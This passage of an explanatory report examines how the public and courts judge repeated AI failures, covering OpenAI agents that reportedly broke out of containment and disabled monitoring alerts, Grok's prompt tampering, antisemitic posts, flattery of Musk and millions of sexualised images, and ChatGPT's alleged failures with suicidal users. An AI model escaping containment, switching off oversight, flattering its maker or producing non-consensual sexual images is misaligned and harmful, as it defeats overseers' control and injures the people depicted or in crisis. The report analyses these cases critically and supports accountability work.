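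Timothy Coombs, a communication researcher, applied similar ideas to organisations in his situational crisis communication theory, which sorts crises by how much responsibility the public assigns. The public blames a company little when it is a victim, for example of product tampering by an outsider, somewhat more for a technical accident, and most for human error or deliberate misconduct. If the company has a history of similar crises, or of treating people badly, the blame rises a level, so the public judges a technical accident about as harshly as misconduct. Coombs therefore advises a company with such a history to apologise or pay compensation rather than make excuses.

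Coombs wrote for managers who want to protect a reputation. His theory predicts what the public will think, not whether the public is right, and companies can use it to manage blame without fixing anything. In *Examining the Effect of Crisis History and Crisis Communication Strategies*, a master's thesis based on an experiment with 160 students, Huang advises managers to explain that the present crisis is a different type from past ones. That explanation may be true and useful, but outsiders should ask whether the company is comparing the outputs or the causes.

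Lee and Kim (2016), in *The buffering effect of industry-wide crisis history during crisis*, tested the effect of a bad record directly. They told American students about a fictional online retailer whose server fault had exposed the personal data of a million customers. Each student read either that the retailer had a history of significant leaks or that it had had only a minor one. Each also read either that major leaks were frequent across the industry or that the industry had had only a few minor ones. The 235 students who gave complete answers then rated the company on seven-point scales.

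Students who read about the worse company record blamed the retailer more (5.52 against 4.87) and rated its reputation lower (2.99 against 3.68). They were also more inclined to see the cause as lasting and internal to the company. All of them had read about the same server fault, so the extra blame came from the record alone. The industry's record had the opposite effect, which Lee and Kim had not expected. Students who thought leaks were common everywhere blamed the retailer less (4.95 against 5.43) but didn't rate its reputation any higher.

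The descriptions varied both the frequency and severity of past leaks, so the experiment can't separate the two. The effects are also modest, about half a point, and come from students imagining a company they had never heard of. Other results are mixed. Lee and Kim note that Coombs himself, in follow-up tests published in 2004, found that crisis history had no effect for a product recall caused by a technical error.

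With AI, people can also blame the system itself. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors, each judging two of four invented cases, such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. The jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the person using the AI, the company deploying it and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

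In the first round, 36% of the jurors gave the AI system some of the blame. In the second, they shifted that blame to the victim or the user instead of the company in 27% to 73% of those cases, depending on how Nguyen and colleagues measured it. The experiment did not vary whether the company had failed before, so it can't show how jurors treat repeated failures. It does suggest how a bad record could go unnoticed, because people who blame each failure on the AI or a careless user may never add the failures up against the company.

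De Freitas (2025) reports in *Don't Let an AI Failure Harm Your Brand* that when an AI system fails, people tend to blame the AI first, but that they blame a company more if it overstated what its AI could do.

### Hindsight

After a failure, people tend to think it was more predictable than it was. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), the legal scholars Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked one group whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and most thought a flood was too unlikely to justify it. Kamin and Rachlinski told another group that the city had skipped the precaution and a flood had happened, and most of that group called the decision negligent.

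Repetition makes hindsight bias worse, because after a second failure the first looks like an obvious warning. At the time, it may have been one of hundreds of reports, most of which turned out not to matter. The best protection against this bias is evidence from before the failure. Before OpenAI launched the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, its testers said the model felt slightly off, which counts as a warning even without hindsight. A critic who says only that a developer "should have known" has to show what it could have known and what it would have had to give up to act on every similar warning.

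Hindsight also makes it easy to find a common cause. Almost any two failures at one company share something if the description is broad enough, and "inadequate testing" would cover most of the AI Incident Database. A shared root cause should be specific enough that an investigator could look for it in the second failure and not find it. Observers can also write down in advance how likely another failure would be if the company were careless and if it were not. Otherwise, they may decide afterwards that the failure was nearly inevitable for a careless company and nearly impossible for a careful one, which produces a huge likelihood ratio that no evidence supports.

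### "Every major lab has this problem"

Responding to California's lawsuit, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri complained that the state was targeting one company for "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab", according to The Vanguard. The complaint has some merit. NPR reports that Anthropic and Meta have both said their AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have.

The reply works best as an explanation of why agents try to break out at all. If agents from several companies do so despite differences in training and management, the cause is probably something the companies share, such as the way they train agents to complete tasks. New management at OpenAI would not remove that cause. The reply also raises a fair question about why a state would sue one company and not the others, though the answer would not show whether that company took enough care.

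But if every lab has the problem, the failures are not isolated, so a company can't consistently call one incident a fluke and the next an industry-wide challenge. Anyone who gives this reply concedes that the failures share an uncorrected root cause and disputes only whether that cause is unique to OpenAI. They also imply that the failures will continue unless somebody adds precautions.

When a hazard is known across an industry, each company in it has also been warned. American courts have long refused to treat common practice as a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tugs then did without them. By contrast, the students in Lee and Kim's experiment blamed the retailer less when leaks were common. They may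 have reasoned that the problem was hard to prevent, but a retailer that had seen its competitors leak data also had more reason to check its own servers.

An agent's attempt to break out is a separate problem from the company's failure to stop it. Agents at every lab may tend to try this, but each company chooses how to contain its agents, what they can reach and who watches them. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR. Incidents at Anthropic or Meta don't excuse that omission unless they show that the monitoring would not have worked.

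In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This supports the claim that the technical problem is difficult, but it also gives OpenAI a reason to restrict what agents can reach instead of relying on monitoring to catch them afterwards. The report came out three months after the attack, so it can't by itself establish what OpenAI should have known in July.

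The reply harms the rest of the industry if people believe it. *Systemic Attribution Explanation for Negative Crisis Spillover* (Chang and Rim, 2026) reports two experiments, each with 209 people, about an invented maker of solar panels. In one, the company had lied about its panels' efficiency, and in the other, the panels had deteriorated. Some participants first read that the company had failed this way before, some read that the problem was common in the industry, and others read neither. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale whether the cause lay more with the company or the industry.

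Reading about the company's own record shifted blame towards the company, by 0.67 points in the first experiment and 0.53 in the second. Reading that the problem was common shifted blame towards the industry, by 0.60 and 1.51 points. People who blamed the industry more also trusted it less. This is only a correlation, since Chang and Rim measured both blame and trust at the end, but it suggests that a company may lower trust in the whole industry, itself included, if it persuades the public that all its rivals have the same defect.

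Two comparisons would show how far OpenAI's reply is right. The first would put agents from several labs into the same test environment, with the same tasks and weaknesses, and record how often each breaks out. Similar rates would point to a shared technical difficulty. The second would run the same agent behind each lab's own containment and monitoring, and record how often it gets out and how long staff take to notice. Large differences would point to differences in the labs' precautions.

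Real incident records could add to this if every lab reported how many times it ran its agents, which outside systems those agents could reach, what share of escapes its own staff found, and whether earlier fixes kept working. If rivals ran similar agents with tighter limits and had far fewer escapes per run, OpenAI could not blame the technology for the difference. If rivals had as many escapes per run despite the tighter limits, OpenAI would be largely right to blame the technology, and every lab would have a reason to run fewer such agents until it could contain them.

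## Did xAI's explanations of Grok's failures hold up?

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and the company owns X, the social network formerly called Twitter. People use xAI's chatbot, Grok, in a separate app or by tagging @grok in a post on X, where replies are public. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in early 2026, and the business is now called SpaceXAI. It was still called xAI when the failures in this table began.

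| Failure | xAI's explanation | Promised corrective action | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025: Grok's prompt told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation | An employee changed the prompt without asking anyone | None reported beyond undoing the change | Someone made another unapproved prompt change in May |
| May 14, 2025: Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated replies | Someone made an "unauthorized modification" and got around the review process | Publish the prompts, prevent unreviewed edits, monitor replies around the clock | In July, Grok ran for 16 hours on instructions missing from the published prompts |
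| July 8, 2025: Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks | A code update added old instructions to the prompt | Delete the instructions, rebuild the system, add monitoring and checks before release | A new model, Grok 4, repeated the name "MechaHitler" |
| July 2025: Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own | The model tried to align itself with its maker | Tell Grok in the prompt to reason independently | Grok flattered Musk in November |
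| November 2025: Grok called Musk fitter than LeBron James and smarter than Einstein | Musk blamed "adversarial prompting" | None reported in advance, though xAI reportedly changed the prompt | Grok gave different answers within hours |
| Late December 2025 to January 2026: Grok made sexualised images of real people, including children | Musk said "adversarial hacking" of prompts might sometimes cause surprises | Limit image tools to paying users, then block such images on X, and elsewhere only where they are illegal | Reporters still obtained such images in late January |

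### Two prompt changes that nobody approved

In February 2025, X users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation and found, in the reasoning it displayed, an instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed that the instruction was real. According to Fortune's *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee* (2025), he said that a former OpenAI employee who had not fully absorbed xAI's culture had changed the prompt without asking for confirmation. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, adds that Babuschkin denied Musk was involved.

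Outsiders could confirm that the instruction had existed and that xAI had removed it. Futurism's *Get Grokked* reports that Grok's instructions no longer contained it. But outsiders could not check who wrote it or whether Musk knew. Even if Babuschkin's account is entirely true, xAI had let one employee rewrite Grok's instructions unchecked, regardless of where that employee had worked before.

Three months later, Grok began answering questions about baseball salaries and the renaming of HBO's streaming service with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that someone had changed the X bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14 to make it give a specific response on a political topic. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that this person had circumvented the existing review. xAI promised to publish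 its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to watch for bad replies at all hours.

An inserted instruction would explain why Grok suddenly began bringing up "white genocide" in so many unrelated conversations. The same month, Grok also said it was sceptical that the Nazis had murdered six million Jews, and xAI attributed this to the same change, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. The instruction explains this reply less well, because text about South Africa would not obviously produce doubts about the Holocaust. xAI described the inserted text without quoting it, so nobody outside the company could test whether it had this effect.

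xAI also did not identify the person responsible. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* suggests that it may have been Musk, who had shared a misleading post about murdered white farmers the day before, which Grok then contradicted. Gizmodo admits it has no proof and that employees might have acted on their own to please him.

The February and May failures share a root cause, regardless of who made the May change, because both times someone changed the live prompt without approval. xAI's promise to require review was the right corrective action, but xAI should have made it in response to the February failure.

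### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

On July 8, Grok recommended Hitler as the person to deal with "anti-white hate", wrote about people with Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI disabled the bot on X that afternoon. Later that week, it published its most detailed explanation of any Grok failure. *Groks instructies*, a personal web page in Dutch, reproduces the explanation in full, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes much of it.

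According to xAI, a code update at about 11 p.m. on July 7 accidentally added a set of retired instructions to the bot's prompt. Its engineers then ran ablations, removing parts of the system to see which mattered, and identified three lines as the cause. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, another told it to reflect the tone and context of a user's post, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI said these lines led Grok to echo the extremism in a thread when it should have refused. The company deleted the instructions and reran the threads that had set off the posts.

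This explanation is specific enough to test. The times are consistent, since xAI disabled the bot at 3:13 p.m., about 16 hours after the update. xAI also said that its other services using the same models had not misbehaved, which fits a fault in the X bot's instructions. Because xAI quoted those instructions, anyone with access to the same version of the model could add them to the published prompt and see whether the behaviour returned.

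The published prompts were less helpful than xAI had promised in May. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, points out that the line about offending people appears nowhere in the prompts' published history. That doesn't refute xAI's account, because a file that staff updated by hand would not include instructions added by accident. But it means the file contained what xAI intended to send to Grok, which could differ from what Grok received. Willison recommended that xAI update the file automatically whenever it deployed a new prompt. Before July, someone had asked xAI to disclose its other means of steering Grok, and Babuschkin had answered "Good point", according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

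The file did contain a different instruction that xAI's statement left out. Over the July 4 weekend, the company had told Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them (Fortune, 2025). The New York Times tested Grok before and after such edits and found that by July 11, xAI's updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. After the antisemitic posts, xAI removed the instruction about "politically incorrect" claims from the prompt for Grok 3, the model then in use, but the prompt for the newer Grok 4 contained a similar one, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*.

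xAI withdrew an instruction that it had not blamed, possibly out of caution. The published instruction had been in place for a day or more before the worst posts, which suggests that something else triggered them. The accidental update fits that timing. The two sets of instructions could also have caused the posts together, and xAI reported no experiment that would rule this out.

In its statement, xAI explained even less about why the safeguards failed. It wrote that it normally tests the whole bot, including its prompt, before releasing changes. If so, the July 7 update either skipped those tests or passed them. xAI did not say which, and the two problems need different fixes. It also did not say whether the round-the-clock monitoring team existed yet or, if it did, what the team had done overnight.

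Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". This is compatible with xAI's account, but it doesn't explain why the problem began that week or why some of the Nazi references, according to Engadget, came without any prompting. Grok's output attributed the problem to "an earlier model iteration", but xAI said the model was not at fault.

### Grok's opinions of its owner

Grok 4 replaced the earlier model on July 9, and users soon noticed that it searched for Musk's posts before answering controversial questions. When asked for its surname, it searched the web, found jokes about the previous week and answered "MechaHitler". xAI said that the model, which could identify xAI as its developer, had searched for Musk's or the company's views to match them. Willison (2025) links to the changes xAI made in its published prompts, one of which told Grok to base its answers on independent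 analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI.

Outsiders could check this explanation better than any of the others, because they could see the searches, read the new instruction and repeat the questions. The fix was weaker, since xAI told the model in its prompt to stop the behavior but didn't remove whatever caused it. xAI had used the same kind of fix in February. After Grok said that Musk and Trump deserved the death penalty, the company instructed it to reply that an AI may not make that choice.

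In November, Grok's flattery of Musk suggested that the model still gave his views or reputation special weight. Musk blamed adversarial prompting, which means wording a request to trick a model into saying something its makers tried to prevent. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* reports that xAI appeared to be deleting the posts. Users had posted many of their questions publicly, so readers could check Musk's explanation against them. The Daily Beast's *Musk Makes His Hitler Loving Chatbot Praise Him as a Handsome Genius* found that many of the questions were open-ended. Adversarial prompting may explain the most absurd replies, but it can't explain Grok's flattering answers to open-ended questions.

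The reported repair also suggests another cause. According to a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, *Grok's Founder-Flattering Answers Lead to Deletions and System-Prompt Change*, xAI limited Grok's use of older posts by Musk and xAI as sources. That would make sense if Grok had been absorbing praise from what it read, but it would do little against users who set out to trick it.

### How many sexualised images did Grok make?

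In December 2025, xAI built its image-editing tools into X, letting anyone with an account ask @grok to alter a photograph. Many users asked it to undress women and children or put them in bikinis, and the bot posted the results publicly. Interest surged on December 31, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports more than 4.4 million Grok images in the following nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

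The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok made over 11 days, starting on December 29. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH classed 12,995 of the sampled images as sexualised, and 101 of those as likely to show children. Each sampled image represents about 231 of the total, which gives estimates of roughly 3 million sexualised images, including 23,000 of children.

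Sampling error hardly affects the larger figure, which has a 95% margin of error of about plus or minus 30,000 images. The figure for children is less certain because it is based on only 101 images, and its 95% confidence interval is about 19,000 to 28,000.

Misclassification is a greater worry. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that CCDH used an AI tool to sort the images. If the tool wrongly flagged one image in 1,000 as a sexualised child, about 20 of the 101 would be false positives. South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* reports that, according to a spokesperson, the estimate was based on a manually reviewed sample. That review should have caught some of these errors.

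The definition is also broad enough to include photorealistic pictures of people in underwear or swimwear. CCDH did not look at the requests, so its figure of 3 million includes pictures of invented people as well as real people who never consented, and can't be read as a count of victims.

Other estimates used different methods and reached the same order of magnitude. Conger and colleagues analysed 525,000 images with two AI models, checked a selection by hand, and estimated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, or about 8,300 an hour. Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported that the researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over one day. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in minimal attire in 53%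 of more than 20,000 images.

Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images" made by Grok, and that Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal. He added that adversarial hacking of prompts might occasionally have unexpected results, which the company would fix at once. His first statement and CCDH's estimate could both be true, because CCDH counted children in revealing clothes or sexual poses, whether or not they were naked. Hacking is a poor explanation for millions of images, because most of them apparently needed only a plain request.

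### What the restrictions changed

On January 8 or 9 (reports differ), X limited Grok's image tools to paying users. On January 14, it said that nobody could use Grok's X account to edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. It also said it would block the generation of such images, on X and in the Grok app, in places where they are illegal.

These measures sharply reduced the number of sexualised images Grok posted publicly, but did less elsewhere. Conger and colleagues found that @grok mostly ignored requests to show people in bikinis but still showed them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that users of the app and website could still make sexual images in private. CCDH found that 29% of the sexualised images of children in its sample remained on X on January 15.

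Reuters then tested the restrictions. Nine of its reporters, six men and three women in the United States and Britain, uploaded fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked Grok to put the subjects in sexual or humiliating poses. They invented stories in which the people pictured had not consented. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent* gives the results:

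- From January 14 to 16, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%). In 31 of the 45 cases, a reporter had said the subject was especially vulnerable, and in 17 that the image would be used to degrade the person.
- On January 27 and 28, it complied with 29 of 43 (67%).

Reuters could not tell whether the drop reflected a change by xAI or chance. If nothing had changed and both batches were equally difficult, a gap this large would arise about one time in ten. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama declined all the identical or near-identical requests Reuters gave them.

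The test has limits. Reuters did not ask for nudity or explicit sex acts. It began the first batch on the day xAI announced its new rules, which may not have taken full effect by then, though the second batch came two weeks later. xAI had also promised to block private generation only where the images were illegal, without saying where that was, so some of the images may not have broken that promise. xAI did not answer Reuters' detailed questions and repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies".

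A separate check suggests that the public restriction was also incomplete. Particle.news' *New Tests Find Musk's Grok Still Generates Non-Consensual Sexualized Images* reported that the news site MediaNama saw @grok still undressing women in users' photographs, with limits that varied between paid accounts. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation by the magazine WIRED had found sexualised AI images of prominent women still on Grok's platform. Old images could remain online even if Grok had stopped producing new ones. But xAI removed the pages only after a journalist supplied the links, which suggests that it was not finding them itself.

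### Unrelated accidents or a shared cause?

The case that the failures were unrelated accidents rests on their different immediate causes. Someone edited the prompt in February and May, a code update went wrong in July, Grok 4 wrongly inferred whose opinions to give, and the images came from a new feature. xAI was also moving fast to catch up with older rivals, and every change to a popular chatbot carries some risk. By this reading, xAI had a bad year, and its detailed July statement suggested it was learning.

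That reading is hardest to defend for the failures in February, May and July. Each time, instructions that nobody had properly approved reached the public bot. The main evidence for this is xAI's own statements. The company's promise to review prompt edits did not cover old instructions arriving through code. With a more careful diagnosis in May, xAI would have checked every way text could enter the prompt.

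The images need another explanation, because xAI chose to release the feature. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin spoke to more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI for *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*. Some said that X's safety teams had repeatedly warned managers that the tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. One person who worked on the image generator had seen requests to undress people since spring 2025, and estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of them. In June, a post on X complaining about this drew more than 27 million views. xAI made the tools available to every X user six months later.

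Two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that xAI's AI safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025, compared with dozens at OpenAI and other rivals. This team dealt with major harms such as cyberweapons, so its size is only indirect evidence about prompt changes or bikini pictures. A few senior leaders were responsible for preventing other widespread harms, and three of them announced their departures in early December, just before the flood of bikini pictures began. Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who led research and safety, left in February 2026, according to Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026).

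Former employees also describe a deliberate preference for fewer limits. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* reports that one told The Verge Musk regarded safety measures as censorship. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) covers a lawsuit in which the engineer Devin Kim alleges that xAI dismissed him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety concerns to its leaders. Musk has said some departures were part of a restructuring to "improve speed of execution". He and xAI did not respond to Siddiqui and colleagues' detailed questions.

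Documents support part of what the former employees say, though most spoke anonymously and people who leave a company unhappy may exaggerate. Siddiqui and colleagues obtained a waiver asking staff to accept work with sexual material, and instructions telling one of Grok's companion characters to be jealous, possessive and "always a little horny". Musk says that Grok's adult setting permits upper-body nudity of imaginary adults in the United States. A company may lawfully offer that. Editing photographs of real people is a separate choice, and the refusals of xAI's rivals show that an image tool can work without it.

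A single root cause would have to be very broad to cover all six failures. The evidence better supports two causes: poor control over what entered Grok's prompt, and a willingness to release sexual features over the objections of safety staff. The flattery of Musk fits neither very well and may have come from what Grok read. After the images caused an outcry, xAI advertised for more safety staff, which addresses the staff shortage but not whether managers will listen to them. By then, regulators in Britain and the European Union had opened investigations. The scandal had also helped Grok, whose average daily downloads rose 72% in the first 19 days of January compared with the same period in December.

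## Did OpenAI's fixes for ChatGPT's harm to vulnerable users hold up?

Most of Grok's failures appeared in public posts, so anyone could see when they came back. ChatGPT conversations are private, so outsiders have learned how it responds to people in crisis mainly through lawsuits, often long after the harm.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, filed the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI on August 26 of that year. They allege that ChatGPT coached him in planning his death. According to Fortune (2025), they also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious his conversations were but did not end them, because the company put engagement ahead of his safety. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. Adam died about two weeks before OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update, so that update can't have caused the replies he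 received.

### What OpenAI said and changed

Before the Raines sued, OpenAI had acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. On the day of the suit, it gave a fuller account in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). It wrote that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions" because parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might suggest a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that its training should have prevented. OpenAI also said that its classifiers, the programs that decide what to block, sometimes underestimated how serious the content was.

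The explanation about long conversations is specific enough to test. A researcher can make the same request at the start of a conversation and again after 200 messages, and compare the answers. But OpenAI published no failure rates, and it didn't say when it had discovered the problem, only that it had learned of it "over time".

OpenAI made these changes over the following nine months:

- In September 2025, it introduced parental controls, which can notify parents when the system detects that a teenager is in acute distress.
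- By late October, it had updated ChatGPT's default model and begun rerouting sensitive conversations to models it considered safer.
- In January 2026, it began estimating users' ages from their behaviour, so that it could apply its teenage protections to people who had not given their real age.
- In February, it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It had first removed the model in August 2025 but restored it for paying users after they complained.
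- In May, it launched Trusted Contact, which lets adults nominate someone for OpenAI to notify in a crisis, and "safety summaries", which carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones.

OpenAI released the parental controls within a month, as it had promised in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). However, they work only if a parent and teenager link their accounts, and Trusted Contact works only for adults who sign up. Everyone else depends on the model and the classifiers.

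### OpenAI's own measurements

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 27, 2025) estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, and the Australian Psychological Society calculated that this comes to about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to detect and that small changes in method could change the estimate considerably.

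It also claimed that the updated model gave undesired responses 65% to 80% less often, and published three kinds of evidence:

| Subject of conversation | Fall in undesired responses, live conversations | Fall in undesired responses, rated by clinicians | Good responses in automated tests, August and October versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 65% | 39% (677 responses) | 27% and 92% |
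| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% (630 responses) | 77% and 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | about 80% | 42% (507 responses) | 50% and 97% |

The figures for live conversations compare the October version of GPT-5 with the version released on August 15, while the clinicians compared the October version with the older GPT-4o. Each automated test used more than 1,000 conversations that OpenAI chose because models tended to fail them, so the scores do not measure how the models perform in ordinary use.

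All the measurements show improvement, which is some reason to believe that the model improved. But OpenAI wrote the definitions of a good response and used them both to train the model and to score it. If the definitions left something out, neither the training nor the scores would reveal it. The clinicians provide a partial check, although OpenAI recruited them and some also wrote ideal responses for it. They agreed with one another about whether a response was acceptable 71% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% if they had chosen at random.

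In August, OpenAI said that GPT-5 reduced poor responses in mental health emergencies by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o. In October, it disclosed that the August version had responded well in only 27% of its difficult test conversations about psychosis and mania. Both statements can be true, but OpenAI's August claim gave no starting rate, so readers could not tell how many failures remained.

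New cases would keep appearing even if OpenAI's figures were exactly right. If, for example, 1% of those 1.2 million people received a harmful answer in a given week, a 65% fall would reduce the number from 12,000 to 4,200.

In October, OpenAI reported that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in a new set of difficult tests of long conversations. In May, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by 50%. A score of 95% can't rise by half, so the second figure must come from a harder test or a different measure. The May tests used conversations in which the danger became clear only gradually, and OpenAI did not publish the starting scores. The later improvement shows that in October OpenAI had not finished fixing the weakness it had described in August.

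The May changes also dealt with danger spread across separate conversations, a problem OpenAI had said nine months earlier that it was researching. OpenAI reported improvements of 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, but again did not give the starting scores.

### What outside tests found

A study by Ryan McBain and colleagues at the research organisation RAND appeared on the day the Raines sued. According to Fortune (2025), it found that ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude all needed "further refinement". Thirteen clinicians rated how risky it would be to answer each of 30 questions about suicide directly, and the researchers then put each question to each chatbot 100 times. None of the chatbots directly answered the riskiest questions, but they did not reliably distinguish between intermediate levels of risk.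 The study used single questions and a ChatGPT model older than GPT-5, so it can't show whether the later fixes worked or how ChatGPT behaves in long conversations.

In October 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the same 120 prompts on subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders. It judged 52 of GPT-4o's answers harmful, and 63 of GPT-5's. The difference could easily be chance, but if GPT-5 had reduced harmful answers by a quarter, the expected number would have been about 39. OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect its early October update and that the researchers had connected to the models directly, without the extra safeguards in the ChatGPT app. Both objections are fair, and repeating the prompts in the app could answer them.

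A month later, the non-profit Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists published tests of GPT-5 in ChatGPT and of three rival chatbots, in which testers posed as teenagers. The chatbots often responded well to explicit statements about suicide in short exchanges but missed warning signs as conversations grew longer. OpenAI had described this weakness in August, although some of the testing may have predated the October update.

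In a 2026 *Nature Medicine* paper, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, a separate feature for medical questions, on 16 variations of each of 60 scenarios, only some of which involved suicidal thoughts. The feature's crisis message appeared more often for people who described no specific plan than for those who did, the reverse of what a safeguard should do.

All of these tests predate the May 2026 changes. They also used different models, prompts and standards, so they can't show how much ChatGPT improved from one version to the next.

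### More lawsuits do not mean more failures

Lawsuits have multiplied since August 2025. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* describes seven filed in California that November over suicides and delusions, and another from the estate of an 83-year-old Connecticut woman whose son killed her and then himself. The November plaintiffs argue that OpenAI released GPT-4o without adequate safeguards.

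The rise in lawsuits is weak evidence that the fixes failed. A suit filed in November may concern conversations from the previous spring, and publicity about one case encourages other families to come forward. To show that a fix failed, someone would need a harmful conversation from after the user received the fix, and a record of which model produced it. OpenAI has this information for every user, while a family may have only one person's chat history.

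On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts. According to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026), they allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust by being agreeable, and that the chatbot reinforces delusions and helps people plan violence. They also accuse the company of misleading the public about these dangers and creating a public nuisance. Several object to how OpenAI marketed ChatGPT to children under 13, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI*. Florida had sued in June, alleging that OpenAI suppressed internal safety warnings.

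The eight states want penalties, damages and court-ordered changes to ChatGPT. They also want the courts to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company had introduced protections for different ages and would keep improving them, but acknowledged that no system is perfect, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*. No court has ruled on the allegations.

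The consumer protection claims partly avoid the problem of causation, because a state can try to prove that OpenAI's safety statements misled people without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death. OpenAI's published measurements could help either side, since they show both improvement and the failures that remained.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the secondary school, and then killed herself. OpenAI has admitted that its automated tools and human investigators had flagged her ChatGPT account, that it banned the account in June 2025 without telling the police, and that she got around the ban with a second account.

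The ban is the clearest example of a failed fix, because OpenAI had identified a dangerous user but did not keep her off ChatGPT. In April, the company said it had improved how it detects repeat violators and handles threats, but its statement gave no figures. Chief executive Sam Altman apologised for not alerting the police.

OpenAI says Van Rootselaar's account did not meet its threshold for a police referral, which required a credible and imminent threat. It decided not to contact the police about Van Rootselaar two months before telling the public, in August 2025, that its reviewers might report an imminent threat of serious harm to others to the police.

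The families allege that safety staff recommended a referral and that OpenAI's leaders overruled them to protect the company's reputation. Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI Hit With Barrage of Lawsuits Over Failure to Report School Shooter* cites a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees took part in the debate. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called it "completely untrue" that the people making these decisions do not prioritise safety. He also denied the plaintiffs' claim that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, was involved. If the families are right, this decision resembles the GPT-4o launch, when managers overruled testers who had noticed a problem.

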